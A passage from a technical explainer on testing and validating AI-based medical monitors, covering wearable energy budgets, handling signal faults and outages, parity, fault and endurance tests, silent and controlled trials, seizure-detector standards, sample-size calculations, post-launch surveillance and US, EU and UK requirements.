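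The comparison favours the patch less if a phone runs the model, because the patch doesn't have to send the full signal. The model uses only about 85 samples a second from each of the two sensors, or 171 bytes a second at one byte per sample. According to the paper, sending 128 bytes a second uses about as much energy as running the accelerator, and either amount fits into one Bluetooth packet.

A phone could also run the more accurate version of the model. To run the network on the accelerator, the researchers converted it to 8-bit numbers, which lowered its accuracy from 97.5% to 90.6% and raised the share of healthy recordings it wrongly flagged from 3% to 10%. Sending the phone two bytes per sample, or 341 bytes a second, would avoid that loss of accuracy and use less than 0.31 mW of the patch's power.

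False positives also use energy, because the patch sends the signal to a clinician whenever it detects a problem. In the paper's worst case, the 8-bit model wrongly flags 10% of its decisions and the patch sends each one separately. That makes 8,934 uploads a day and raises the patch's daily energy use from 7.4 to 31 joules. This is still less than the two larger streams use, but it excludes the energy needed to reconnect a radio that has been off. No clinician could review that many uploads.

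These figures don't give battery life, because they exclude the sensors. If sensing took 1 mW, or 86 joules a day, the patch would use 94 joules a day with the accelerator and 185 with the 2,048-byte stream. The stream would then need twice as much energy in total, compared with 13 times as much when the sensors are excluded. Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes the chips, though the team describes its method in enough detail for others to repeat the measurements.

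A model's speed is a poor guide to its energy use. Zannat reported how quickly the Parkinson's model runs on a Raspberry Pi but did not measure power. A Raspberry Pi typically draws a few watts, which would drain a watch-sized battery in less than an hour.

### Faults that stored files rarely contain

Researchers usually remove broken recordings from a dataset, or never save them. A live monitor needs a planned output for each kind of fault.

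| Fault | How it can mislead the model | What the monitor should output |
|---|---|---|
| Lost packets | Joining the remaining samples hides the gap, and filling it with zeros can look like a stopped heart | No score for windows with too much missing; "signal lost" if the gap continues |
| Loose electrode | Noise can resemble a seizure, and a flat line can resemble asystole | "Check electrode", with its position; scores from the other electrodes only if developers have tested this |
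| Duplicated or out-of-order samples | A repeated heartbeat raises the heart rate | The same output as for an intact signal, once the program has sorted the samples and removed duplicates |
| Clock drift | Events get the wrong times, and signals from two sensors slip apart | Corrected times; a warning if the error is too large to correct |
| Flat battery | Silence can look like a quiet patient | A low-battery warning well in advance, then "monitoring stopped" |
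| Restart | Filters and buffers are empty, so the first scores are unreliable | "Starting" until there is enough signal, then normal monitoring with the patient's own settings |

To recognise the first three faults, the receiver needs a sequence number on each packet and a measure of electrode contact. Waiting for late packets so they can be sorted adds to the latency. After a restart, the program has to recover the alarm's status.

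Clock drift is easy to miss in a short test. A sensor clock that runs 50 parts per million fast gains 0.18 seconds in an hour, 4.3 seconds in a day and 30 seconds in a week. If the receiver processes samples at the rate of its own slower clock, unprocessed samples accumulate. After a week, this backlog delays every alarm by 30 seconds.

A device with a flat battery can't report that it has stopped. The device therefore has to send a short status message every few seconds while it is working, and the receiver has to raise a warning when several in a row fail to arrive.

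A signal-quality check can catch many of these faults before the model scores the window. *On-Device Inference versus Wireless Streaming* recommends a simple check of the signal's frequencies, which should need far less energy than the neural network. Discarding bad windows prevents false alarms but also reduces monitoring time. The loss may be especially large during convulsive seizures, because the shaking disturbs the electrodes. Developers should therefore report how much of the monitored time was usable and count events in the discarded windows as missed.

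### Missing data and normal results

A monitor that can output only "alarm" or "no alarm" will report a disconnected patient as safe. It needs a third output, "no usable data", along with the time of the last good measurement. The program must also store a missing score as missing rather than as zero, which would look the same as a very low risk.

In 2025, Dexcom corrected its G7 and ONE+ phone apps because they didn't properly alert users when the transmitter on the body failed. According to the FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Apps Correction*, the transmitter sent the app an error message, but the app ended the session and displayed "No active sensor" or an invitation to start one instead of raising the expected "Sensor Failed" alert. Someone who was asleep could go for hours without glucose alarms and not know. The FDA had received no reports of injuries.

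A fault in a GE HealthCare system that sends patients' heart signals to a central station had a similar effect. GE HealthCare's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026) describes two ways the connection can fail, cutting off the heart signal until someone restarts the server. Patients monitored only through this system could appear on screen as "NO COMM", with no sound or flashing warning. If a patient also had a bedside monitor, the screen showed "OFF NETWORK" and an alarm sounded. The company knew of no injuries, and the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall GE HealthCare* (2026) attributes the problem to software design.

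When a monitor loses a signal, it can show the loss on screen immediately and sound an alarm only if the loss continues. Loose sensors already cause most of the alarms on some units, so sounding a loud alarm at every gap would be a poor solution. The delay before the alarm should depend on the danger. It might be a few seconds for a patient at risk of cardiac arrest, but much longer for a risk score that changes over hours.

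### Data that arrive after an outage

Suppose a child's monitor loses its connection at 02:00, and the child has a seizure from 02:05 to 02:07. At 02:40 the connection returns and the device sends the signal it has stored. A program that treats this signal as live will raise an alarm 33 minutes after the seizure ended. The parents will run to a sleeping child and may trust the next alarm less.

When the connection returns, the program should process the stored signal in order, using the time of each measurement. If the newest data show that the seizure is still going on, the alarm should sound at once and give the start time. If the seizure has ended, the monitor should show a separate message saying when it happened and that the connection was down. Deleting the stored signal would avoid the stale alarm but hide the seizure, and somebody still needs to check the child.

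Old data can also look like new data on the screen. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2026) describes an iPhone app in which glucose values could queue up while the app ran in the background. When the user opened the app, it flicked through the old values before showing the current one, and alerts could come late. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) System* (2025) reports that an earlier version could stop updating, keep showing an old value and raise no alerts. That recall covered 61,355 users.

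A watch, receiver or insulin pump connected directly to the transmitter still received current values, so a second display gave some protection. A simpler safeguard is to show the age of each value and remove the value once it is too old to act on.

### The parity test

Most of the recalled products here are conventional monitoring systems, but AI monitors depend on the same sensors, networks and displays. The recalls show that these failures happen, but they don't show how often. It is also easier to identify the right test after a failure has happened. Many of the recalls are corrections, so the product stays in use while the company repairs it.

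A parity test checks that the live system gives the same results as the research code:

1. Choose recordings that include every type of alarm, as well as quiet periods, and start from the sensor's raw output.
2. Run them through the research code and save the results of each stage: the filtered signal, the normalised windows, the scores and the alarms.
3. Send the same recordings through the live code at normal speed, using the actual device, network and display.
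4. Compare the two sets of results stage by stage. The first stage that differs by more than rounding error shows where to look for the cause.
5. If the difference is intentional, such as a causal filter or 8-bit numbers, calculate sensitivity and the false alarm rate again from the live results.

The heart patch would probably fail at normalisation. The researchers normalised each recording before cutting it into windows, apparently using the mean of the whole recording, which a live patch can't calculate while it is still recording. Zannat had already streamed eleven recordings through the encoders to time them. Saving the predictions and comparing them with the offline ones would have made a small parity test.

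The test has to continue to the point where a person would notice the alarm. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall HealthCast "Vital Sync" Remote Patient Monitoring System* (2026) concerns a system that passes alarms from bedside monitors to staff elsewhere. Three alarms from one type of bedside monitor, one for a missing pulse and two for missing breaths, never reached the system because nobody had configured them correctly. The company learned of the first missing alarm from a customer. A parity test with one recording for each alarm would have exposed all three. The test should also record the actual sound, because the FDA's *Medical Device Recalls and Early Alerts* lists a 2025 recall of Dexcom receivers with faulty speakers.

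Developers should repeat the test after every change. In the Philips heart-monitoring service, some events that the software had detected, including dangerous fast rhythms and pauses in the heartbeat, never reached the technicians who should have reviewed them. According to the FDA record, somebody had disabled an analysis step, and software versions 6.5 to 7.4 were affected. The fault lasted two years, and the FDA knows of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to it. The service might have passed a test before launch if the step was still switched on then. Sending a set of known events through the live service every day could have revealed the fault within a day, if the set included the kinds of event that depended on the disabled step.

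### The fault test

A fault test uses a recording whose correct alarms are already known:

1. Play the recording without faults and save the output.
2. Play it again and inject one fault at a known time, such as a ten-second loss of packets at minute 20.
3. Measure how long the monitor takes to report the fault, and check that it doesn't display old values or "normal" in the meantime.
4. End the fault and measure how long normal monitoring takes to return. Check for stale alarms, repeated alarms and changed settings.
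5. Repeat with shorter and longer faults, and with faults just before and during a real event.

Several of the failures described above suggest specific faults to inject:

| Fault to inject | Recalled product | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| An error message from a failed transmitter | Dexcom G7 and ONE+ apps | An audible alert that monitoring has stopped |
| A display that stops updating | Dexcom G7 app, 2025 | The old value disappears and the user gets a warning |
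| A queue of old values after time in the background | Dexcom G7 app, 2026 | The current value appears first, and no alert is late |
| A lasting loss of communication with the server | GE HealthCare telemetry | An alarm for every affected patient |

Testing a monitor with simple faults is not enough. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Philips Smarthopping 2.0 AP 1.4 GHz* (2026) concerns a wearable monitor that could fail to reconnect to the central station when a patient moved between two kinds of wireless access point and the signal strength changed quickly. The recall covered 13,470 units. Unplugging a network cable would not have revealed the fault, but walking through a ward with both kinds of access point might have.

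Planned software updates also need fault testing. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall GE Healthcare Portrait* (2026) warns that an update could interrupt monitoring and reset every alarm setting to the factory default. Health Canada's *Portrait Core Services Cssxb* adds that an update could discharge patients from the monitoring system while they were still wearing their devices. GE HealthCare told hospitals to arrange other monitoring before starting an update.

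According to the FDA, a software patch for Philips's central station changed the filters that control which events reach staff's mobile devices, without notifying the user. Health Canada's *Patient Information Center IX* gives the patch's release date as 28 October 2025 and says the company identified the problem in November. A tester could have caught it before release by comparing all the settings before and after installing the patch. Alarms may still work after such an update, so a test that only checks for an alarm at the bedside could miss the change.

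### The endurance test

An endurance test looks for faults that build up over time:

1. Run the complete system for several weeks on the real hardware, with a continuous signal and no restarts.
2. Record memory use, the delay from each sample to its score, and the number of windows scored. A monitor that scores one window a second should score 86,400 a day.
3. Insert the same known event every day and check that the alarm is as prompt in the last week as in the first.
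4. Look for trends as well as failures. A program that uses 2 MB more memory every hour, with 1,000 MB to spare, will pass a two-week test and fail after three weeks.

Some faults take longer to appear than any practical test can run. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Portrait Core Services CSSXB* (2025) describes a GE system that could stop showing patients on its central screen after 425 days of continuous running. Restarting the system resets the count, so the company told hospitals to keep using it and follow the yearly maintenance schedule, which includes a restart. A hospital can be about 60 days late with that maintenance before it reaches the limit.

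Testers can reach some of these faults sooner by changing the starting conditions. A common 32-bit millisecond counter reaches its limit after 49.7 days, but testers can start it a minute before that limit and test the same moment in an afternoon. The FDA record doesn't include the cause of the 425-day fault, so this method might not have found it, but moving the system's clock and counters forward by two years would have been reasonable to try.

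Other faults appear only when a long run and a lost connection coincide. A hospital network assigns each wireless device an address for a limited time. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Patient Information Center iX* (2024) describes what happened if a Philips wearable monitor's address expired while it was offline. The monitor received a new address when it reconnected, but the central station didn't recognise it, so the two failed to synchronise their settings. An endurance test with a perfect connection would not reveal this fault, nor would a brief disconnection on the first day. A tester could reproduce it by setting addresses to expire after five minutes and taking the monitor offline for ten.

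## Validation steps before bedside or home use

A monitor that passes its parity, fault and endurance tests works as designed on known recordings. The developer still has to find out how it performs on new patients and whether its alarms help them. The stages below are ordered so that no one depends on the monitor until there is evidence that it works.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | Result that should stop progress |
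|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Look-ahead, state errors, and event sensitivity and false alarm rate on stored data | Whether live data arrive as expected | Deleting later data changes the output, or accuracy misses the limits set beforehand |
| Silent trial | Accuracy, missing inputs and number of alarms on current patients | How people respond | Sensitivity below the minimum, or more alarms than staff could answer |
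| Supervised use | Whether people notice, understand and answer the alarms while the usual monitoring continues | Whether patients do better than they would have without the alarms | People stop answering, or alarms lead to harmful treatment |
| Controlled trial | The effect on patients, compared with care without the alarms | Rare harms, and effects in very different places | Harm, or too little benefit to justify the burden |
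| Surveillance after launch | Gradual decline, rare faults and the effects of updates | What would have happened without the monitor | Accuracy below the limit, or a fault that hides events; use stops until someone repairs it |

The developer has to set the limits before seeing the results, or they could make almost any result look acceptable. Often no standard value exists. Goldenholz, Karoly and colleagues note in *Minimum clinical utility standards for wearable seizure detectors* that no clear guidelines define how accurate a seizure detector must be. A failed stage doesn't have to end the project, but the repaired monitor needs testing on new patients because the developer used the earlier patients' data to find the fault.

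### Silent trials

*An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* (Shamout, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a silent trial at a New York hospital in May and June 2020. The model predicted from a chest X-ray whether a patient would die, need a breathing tube or go to intensive care within four days. One of these events followed 38 of 375 examinations (10.1%), compared with 20.3% in the stored test set. The trial AUROC was 0.717, slightly below the 0.748 measured on stored data before the trial.

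Events were less common in the trial than in the stored data, which could affect users more than the change in AUROC. With a sensitivity and specificity of 70% in both settings, precision would fall from 37% to 21%. The most common event also changed, from death in the stored data (43% of events) to intensive care admission in the trial (66%). The trial had only 38 positive cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC ran from 0.62 to 0.80, which is too wide to rule out a serious loss of accuracy.

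The model built by Kwong and colleagues failed much more clearly. It predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction, and its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, or chance level, in the silent trial. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format all differed from the development data. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of silent trial data.

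Many silent trials may be unable to detect such a failure. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 studies from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as AUROC or precision, but far fewer reported checking the outputs against what was true of the patients on site. Without that check, a trial can show that the software runs and how many alarms it raises, but not how many of those alarms are correct. The international project CANAIRI is developing guidance for silent trials, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

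*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists useful things to measure in a silent trial: calibration, delay, missing data, performance in subgroups, and how often the model is run on patients it wasn't designed for. A trial of a monitor should also count outages and the alarms each nurse would have received in a shift.

It can be fairly easy to get permission for a silent trial. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British trial that hospital managers could approve as a service evaluation, because nobody treating patients saw the output. In the United States, such studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, but the ethics board must also decide whether the software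 is a medical device.

### Offline and live results for eCART

AgileMD makes eCART, a score that warns when a ward patient may die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The FDA cleared it in June 2024. The clearance summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *K233253 · Agilemd, Inc. · QNL · Jun 21, 2024 · Cardiovascular* (2024), gives results for stored and live data from the same three health systems.

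| | Stored data, 2009–2023 | Live data, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 1,769,461 | 205,946 |
| AUROC | 0.835 | 0.828 |
| Scores above the high-risk threshold | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 38.6% | 33.7% |
| Precision at that threshold | 14.2% | 14.2% |

The AUROC hardly changed, but sensitivity at the high-risk threshold fell by about an eighth. A hospital that planned its staffing from the results on stored data would therefore catch fewer cases than it expected.

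The small drop in AUROC may not reflect a loss of accuracy at all. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, give separate results for each health system:

| Health system | Stored AUROC | Live AUROC | Share of stored scores | Share of live scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.861 | 0.855 | 14% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.872 | 0.873 | 29% | 14% |
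| 3 | 0.807 | 0.817 | 57% | 80% |

The third system had the lowest AUROC in both periods and supplied a much larger share of the live data. This lowered the combined AUROC, even though the score performed slightly better at that system in live use. The change in each system's share of the data may also have affected the sensitivity.

In *Why Real-World Testing Should be a Must for AI Early Warning Devices* (2024), AgileMD adds that the amount of missing data differed notably between the two tests, so it added checks on the quantity and quality of incoming data. The company argues that regulators should require live testing from everyone. It would gain from this rule because it already has the evidence, but the differences it found are a good reason to adopt the rule.

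### Supervised use and controlled trials

In supervised use, a few people receive the alarms while the usual monitoring continues as a safeguard. The evaluator measures how long help takes to arrive, which alarms people ignore and what they do after a false one. The evaluator also has to check whether staff or relatives begin to rely on the monitor and look at the patient less often, which could make a missed event more dangerous.

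DECIDE-AI, the reporting guideline by Vasey and colleagues, covers this stage. Researchers who follow it report how people used the system, what errors occurred and whether anyone changed the software during the study. Other guidelines cover accuracy studies (STARD), trial protocols (SPIRIT-AI) and trial results (CONSORT-AI). All four help readers judge a study, but they don't set the standard a monitor must meet.

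The next step is a controlled trial. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues) found that 70 of 86 trials reported a positive main result. That proportion is a poor guide to a new monitor's chance of success, because many of the trials tested systems that help doctors read medical images, where the doctor is already looking at the screen. Researchers and journals may also be less likely to publish failures.

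### The phased standard for seizure detectors

Epilepsy researchers have a formal standard for stages like these. *Standards for testing and clinical validation of seizure detection devices* (Beniczky and Ryvlin, 2018) sorts studies into five phases according to their patients, recordings, data analysis and alarms, and the reference used to identify seizures.

| Phase | Kind of study |
|---|---|
| 0 | Proof of concept, which can use stored data |
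| 1 and 2 | Early tests on patients, in which researchers may analyse the signals afterwards and choose the threshold once they have seen them |
| 3 | Real-time detection at several centres, with an algorithm and threshold fixed in advance |
| 4 | Use in patients' homes |

A later guideline, *Automated seizure detection using wearable devices* (Beniczky, Wiebe and colleagues, 2021), defines the requirements for phase 3. The study must use a dedicated device that records continuously, and include at least 20 patients and 30 seizures. Experts must identify the seizures from video or video with EEG.

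Fixing the algorithm and threshold in advance prevents researchers from tuning them to the test patients. Running in real time rules out most use of later data and exposes the device to flat batteries and lost connections. A silent trial can meet these phase 3 requirements if it runs on the actual device, but phase 3 doesn't test whether help arrives after an alarm.

Of the 28 studies that the guideline reviewed, three met the phase 3 criteria and two were phase 4, with one counted as both. The devices in the phase 3 studies detected 90–96% of convulsive seizures, with 0.2 to 0.67 false alarms a day. Beniczky and colleagues therefore recommend validated devices for convulsive seizures if somebody can reach the person within five minutes, especially for people who sleep alone. The recommendation is weak because the benefit to patients is uncertain. They don't recommend the devices available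 at the time for other seizures.

Thirty seizures are too few to estimate a device's sensitivity precisely. If the device detects 27 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 73% to 98%. The phase 3 criteria also set no upper limit on false alarms, so a device can complete phase 3 and still produce more false alarms than users can tolerate.

### A phase 3 study of an ECG patch

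In *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone*, Jeppesen, Christensen and colleagues (2025) followed the standard at two Danish epilepsy units. A patch sends the ECG to a phone, which checks for changes in heartbeat timing. The researchers used the first ten patients to fix faults and excluded those patients from the results.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Patients tested | 101 |
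| Patients who had seizures | 36 |
| Those whose heart rate rose by more than 50 beats a minute in the first seizure | 17 |
| Seizures detected in these 17 | 38 of 42 (90%) |
| Seizures detected in the other 19 | 12 of 73 (16%) |
| False alarms in the 17 | 90 in 37 days, or 2.5 a day |

The main result applies only to the 17 patients whose seizures strongly affected the heart. Across all 36 patients, the patch detected 50 of 115 seizures, or 43%. Choosing suitable patients is reasonable, since a smartwatch can measure the rise in heart rate before a family buys the patch. But 17 patients is below the standard's minimum of 20, which the study reaches only by counting people the device isn't meant for.

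In the team's earlier offline studies, the same method raised about one false alarm a day. In live use, the mean was two and a half times as high, although half of the patients had 1.1 a day or fewer. The live study also used a different patch and different patients, so live operation may not be the cause of the increase.

The program's setup needs further testing before home use. The program measures the patient's normal signal for the first 24 hours and sets a threshold 5% above the highest value. In the study, experts identified any seizures on that first day so that the program could exclude them from this measurement. A family can't do this, and an unnoticed seizure could raise the threshold enough to make the program miss later ones.

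When an alarm sounded during the day, the phone asked the patient questions to check whether the alarm was real. Patients or carers used this test for 62 alarms, and it cancelled all 47 false alarms and none of the 15 caused by seizures. With only 15 seizures, the true rate of wrongly cancelled seizure alarms could still be as high as 18%. The researchers also silenced the alarm at night to let patients sleep, which is when 22 of the 42 seizures happened.

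### How many days, events and patients

If false alarms occur at random at a rate of r a week, the chance of having none in T weeks is e^(−rT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one a week, the test has to last long enough for a monitor with exactly that rate to have only a 5% chance of staying quiet:

e^(−T) = 0.05

T = ln 20 ≈ 3.0 weeks, or 21 days

This is the minimum, and many good monitors would fail such a test. One with a true rate of one false alarm every two weeks has only a 22% chance of completing 21 days without any. A longer test can allow a few:

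| False alarms seen | Monitored days needed to show a rate below one a week |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21 |
| 1 | 33 |
| 2 | 44 |
| 3 | 54 |

For sensitivity, the number of events needed depends on the expected sensitivity p and the margin of error d:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.90 and d = 0.05, this gives about 138 events. If the participants fall once a month on average, 46 people would have to wear a fall detector for three months each.

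Both calculations assume that every alarm or event is independent of the others. Events in one patient tend to be alike, so a second seizure from the same person adds less information than a seizure from somebody new. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of events per patient and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five seizures per patient and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 2.2 and the study needs about 304 seizures.

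eCART's live test shows how large this effect can be. Its sensitivity of 33.7% has a published confidence interval of 33.6% to 33.9%, based on 284,678 scores from the 24 hours before a death or transfer. But those scores came from at most about 8,500 hospital stays in which the patient died or went to intensive care. Treating each stay as one observation would widen the margin from about 0.2 points to one point. Churpek and colleagues checked their AUROC by resampling whole clusters of scores and got similar results.

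False alarms cluster as well. In the Danish study, four recordings produced 65 of the 90 false alarms. If one user in five had a false alarm every day and the others never had any, the average would be 1.4 per user per week, but a 21-day test on one person would have an 80% chance of finding none and passing the monitor. Testing 21 people for one day each would reduce that chance to about 1%.

Even a test on many people can be too short to show which of them will have a tolerable false alarm rate at home. Mohamed, Shaikh and Piaggio (2026), in *Automated seizure detection using wearable devices*, combined 31 studies of detectors for convulsive seizures and found a sensitivity of 90% with 1.43 false alarms a day. Monitoring averaged 53 hours per patient, and someone who averages one false alarm a week would have a 73% chance of having none in that time. A study also needs 59 users to have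 a 95% chance of including at least one person with a problem that affects one user in 20.

Controlled trials need even more patients. A trial that assigned patients individually would need about 7,300 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 0.95% to 0.55%, as in the CONCERN trial. CONCERN assigned whole hospital units, with about 800 admissions each. Even if outcomes within a unit were only slightly correlated (ρ = 0.001), a trial of this kind would need about 13,000 patients per group.

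### Home use

A monitor can fail at home because nobody put it on properly. In a study by Halford and colleagues, listed by Beniczky and colleagues, a muscle sensor for convulsive seizures detected all 29 seizures in people who wore it in the right place. Among everyone the researchers set out to monitor, it detected 35 of 46 seizures, or 76%. A home trial should therefore let families set up the device using only the instructions in the box, and include everyone who tries.

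Connections are another weak point. *Data quality evaluation in wearable monitoring* reports that average data loss reached 49% in hospital groups whose wristbands streamed data, compared with up to 9% when the wristbands stored it. Storing the data preserves it for a doctor to review but can't provide an alarm on time. In *Improving epilepsy monitoring using long-term, in-home-bi-modal seizure monitoring device*, poor connections also drained the battery, which lasted at most 12 hours per charge.

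Even trained hospital staff don't always restore a lost signal. In the Danish study, staff didn't address eight technical warnings, and three of the resulting gaps lasted more than 15 hours. Sixteen of the 101 patients asked to have the patch removed early, 14 of them because of skin irritation.

An evaluator can hide such losses by leaving the gaps out of the results. *Automated detection of nocturnal motor seizures using an audio‐video system* describes a bedside camera system that supplied no data for 10.5% of the monitored hours. Three patients had a total of ten seizures during those hours, and the researchers left these seizures out of the sensitivity calculation. The system detected 15 of the 16 major convulsive seizures they counted, a sensitivity of 94%. If the ten excluded seizures had all been of that type, counting them as missed would have lowered sensitivity to 58%. If all ten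 had been minor movements, they would have made almost no difference to the results.

Seizures at home are also hard to verify, because few families can have continuous EEG and video there. Seizure diaries are a poor substitute. Beniczky and colleagues cite research in which patients failed to recognise 86% of their night-time seizures. If a study treats the diary as the truth, a monitor that correctly detects one of these seizures will appear to have raised a false alarm. Experts can review the stored signal around each alarm, but to find seizures the monitor missed, they also need video from some randomly chosen nights.

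Somebody also has to answer. Suppose a person wears the device 80% of the time, it has a working connection for 90% of that time, it detects 90% of seizures while connected, and a relative arrives within five minutes of 80% of alarms. Then

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 52%

of seizures lead to prompt help. Unannounced test alarms at different hours can show whether the last figure is realistic. If the only relative works nights, a better algorithm won't help much, and the family needs a second contact or a call service before relying on the device.

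The rate of false alarms can also differ greatly between homes. Beniczky and colleagues cite a follow-up of 71 wristband users with a median of 0.1 false alarms a day, or one every ten days, and a mean of 1.4. A few users must have had many each day to raise the mean so far above the median. Seven of the 71 stopped wearing the device.

### Surveillance after launch

Patients, treatments and equipment keep changing after launch. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, divide surveillance into checks on the data and checks on the model. If the true outcomes are known, the hospital can raise a warning when

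current performance < performance at validation − allowed loss

Detecting a drop in sensitivity is slow when events are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false warning, a hospital needs about 69 events. At ten events a month, that takes about seven months. Correct alarms can also look false when treatment prevents the event they predicted, so a fall in precision doesn't always mean the monitor is getting worse.

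Checks that don't need outcomes are faster. A sudden change in the share of missing laboratory results, or in the number of alarms per patient, can reveal a broken data feed within a day. But these checks don't show whether the alarms are still correct, so a hospital also needs checks that use outcomes.

Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models for kidney injury. The models continued to rank patients well, but their predicted risks became less accurate. Checking AUROC alone would have missed this. Retraining can correct such drift, but it can also reduce a model's ability to recognise rare conditions. An updated monitor should therefore go through replay testing again, on both old and new recordings, and then a short silent trial.

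There is little evidence on how well hospitals assign responsibility for a model or decide when to retire it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many descriptions of how organisations should do this, but few direct studies of what they actually do.

### Requirements in the US, EU and UK

In the United States, eCART falls under a rule for software that predicts cardiovascular events from vital signs. The rule, reproduced in the clearance record from Innolitics, requires manufacturers to describe the algorithm, the checks on data quality and the effects of a component failure. They must also validate the algorithm on independent data that represent the intended patients, test whether users could misread the output, and give the expected time between a warning and the event.

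The rule does not explicitly require a live test, but it does require consistent output across the range of data quality found in practice. AgileMD credits the FDA with pushing for thorough testing of eCART, but many other devices reached the market with less testing. The company cites a review by Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues of 521 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2022. The review found no clinical validation data for 43% of the devices and only retrospective data for another 28%. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports on a newer analysis of 1,357 authorised devices, only three of which researchers had evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

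After clearance, US manufacturers must report device-related injuries and deaths and review every design change, even one that doesn't need a new clearance. They can also ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which describes planned model updates and how the company will test them. The reporting and review duties don't include routinely measuring accuracy in each hospital.

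The European Union's Medical Device Regulation places monitoring software in a higher risk class if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put a patient in immediate danger. An independent body must assess such software before sale and review significant changes to it. The manufacturer must collect data on the product throughout its life and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, will add requirements for record-keeping and human oversight for many of these products.

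Great Britain tightened its post-market surveillance rules in June 2025. Manufacturers must have a plan for collecting safety data after sale and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. NHS hospitals in England must also prepare a safety case for new health software under the DCB0160 standard. The chest X-ray project used its silent trial as evidence for its safety case.

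### The case for lighter requirements

Every extra validation stage delays a monitor that might work. Beniczky and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which people who had convulsive seizures and did not share a bedroom had a 67-fold higher risk of sudden unexpected death. People in that position may have no alarm at all if they can't use an imperfect one.

A trial large enough to show fewer deaths is also hardly practical. Mohamed and colleagues put the rate of sudden death among candidates for epilepsy surgery at up to 9 per 1,000 patient-years. Even if a device halved this high rate, researchers would need about 5,200 patient-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. By the time they finished, the manufacturer would probably have replaced the device.

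These are good reasons not to demand proof of fewer deaths, but they don't justify skipping the other stages. The COVID-19 silent trial took about five weeks, and Kwong and colleagues' trial showed that a model had become useless. *AI as an intervention* acknowledges that randomised trials are expensive and recommends running silent trials first to learn more.

Researchers can also choose an outcome that is more common than death. According to Beniczky and colleagues, a quarter of people with convulsive seizures have a serious seizure-related injury each year. If alarms halved that share, a one-year trial would need only about 150 people in each group. That is optimistic, because many injuries happen in the first seconds of a seizure, before anyone can arrive. If alarms reduced the share by a quarter, the trial would need about 680 people per group, which is still feasible for a widely sold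 device.

The amount of evidence needed should depend on what the monitor replaces. If a family adds an alarm and continues its usual checks, the main risks are lost sleep and misplaced confidence, so a phase 3 study followed by a supervised home trial may be enough. If a hospital wants to use a monitor so that fewer staff watch patients, a missed event could leave a patient without help that staff would have given, so that use calls for a controlled trial first.
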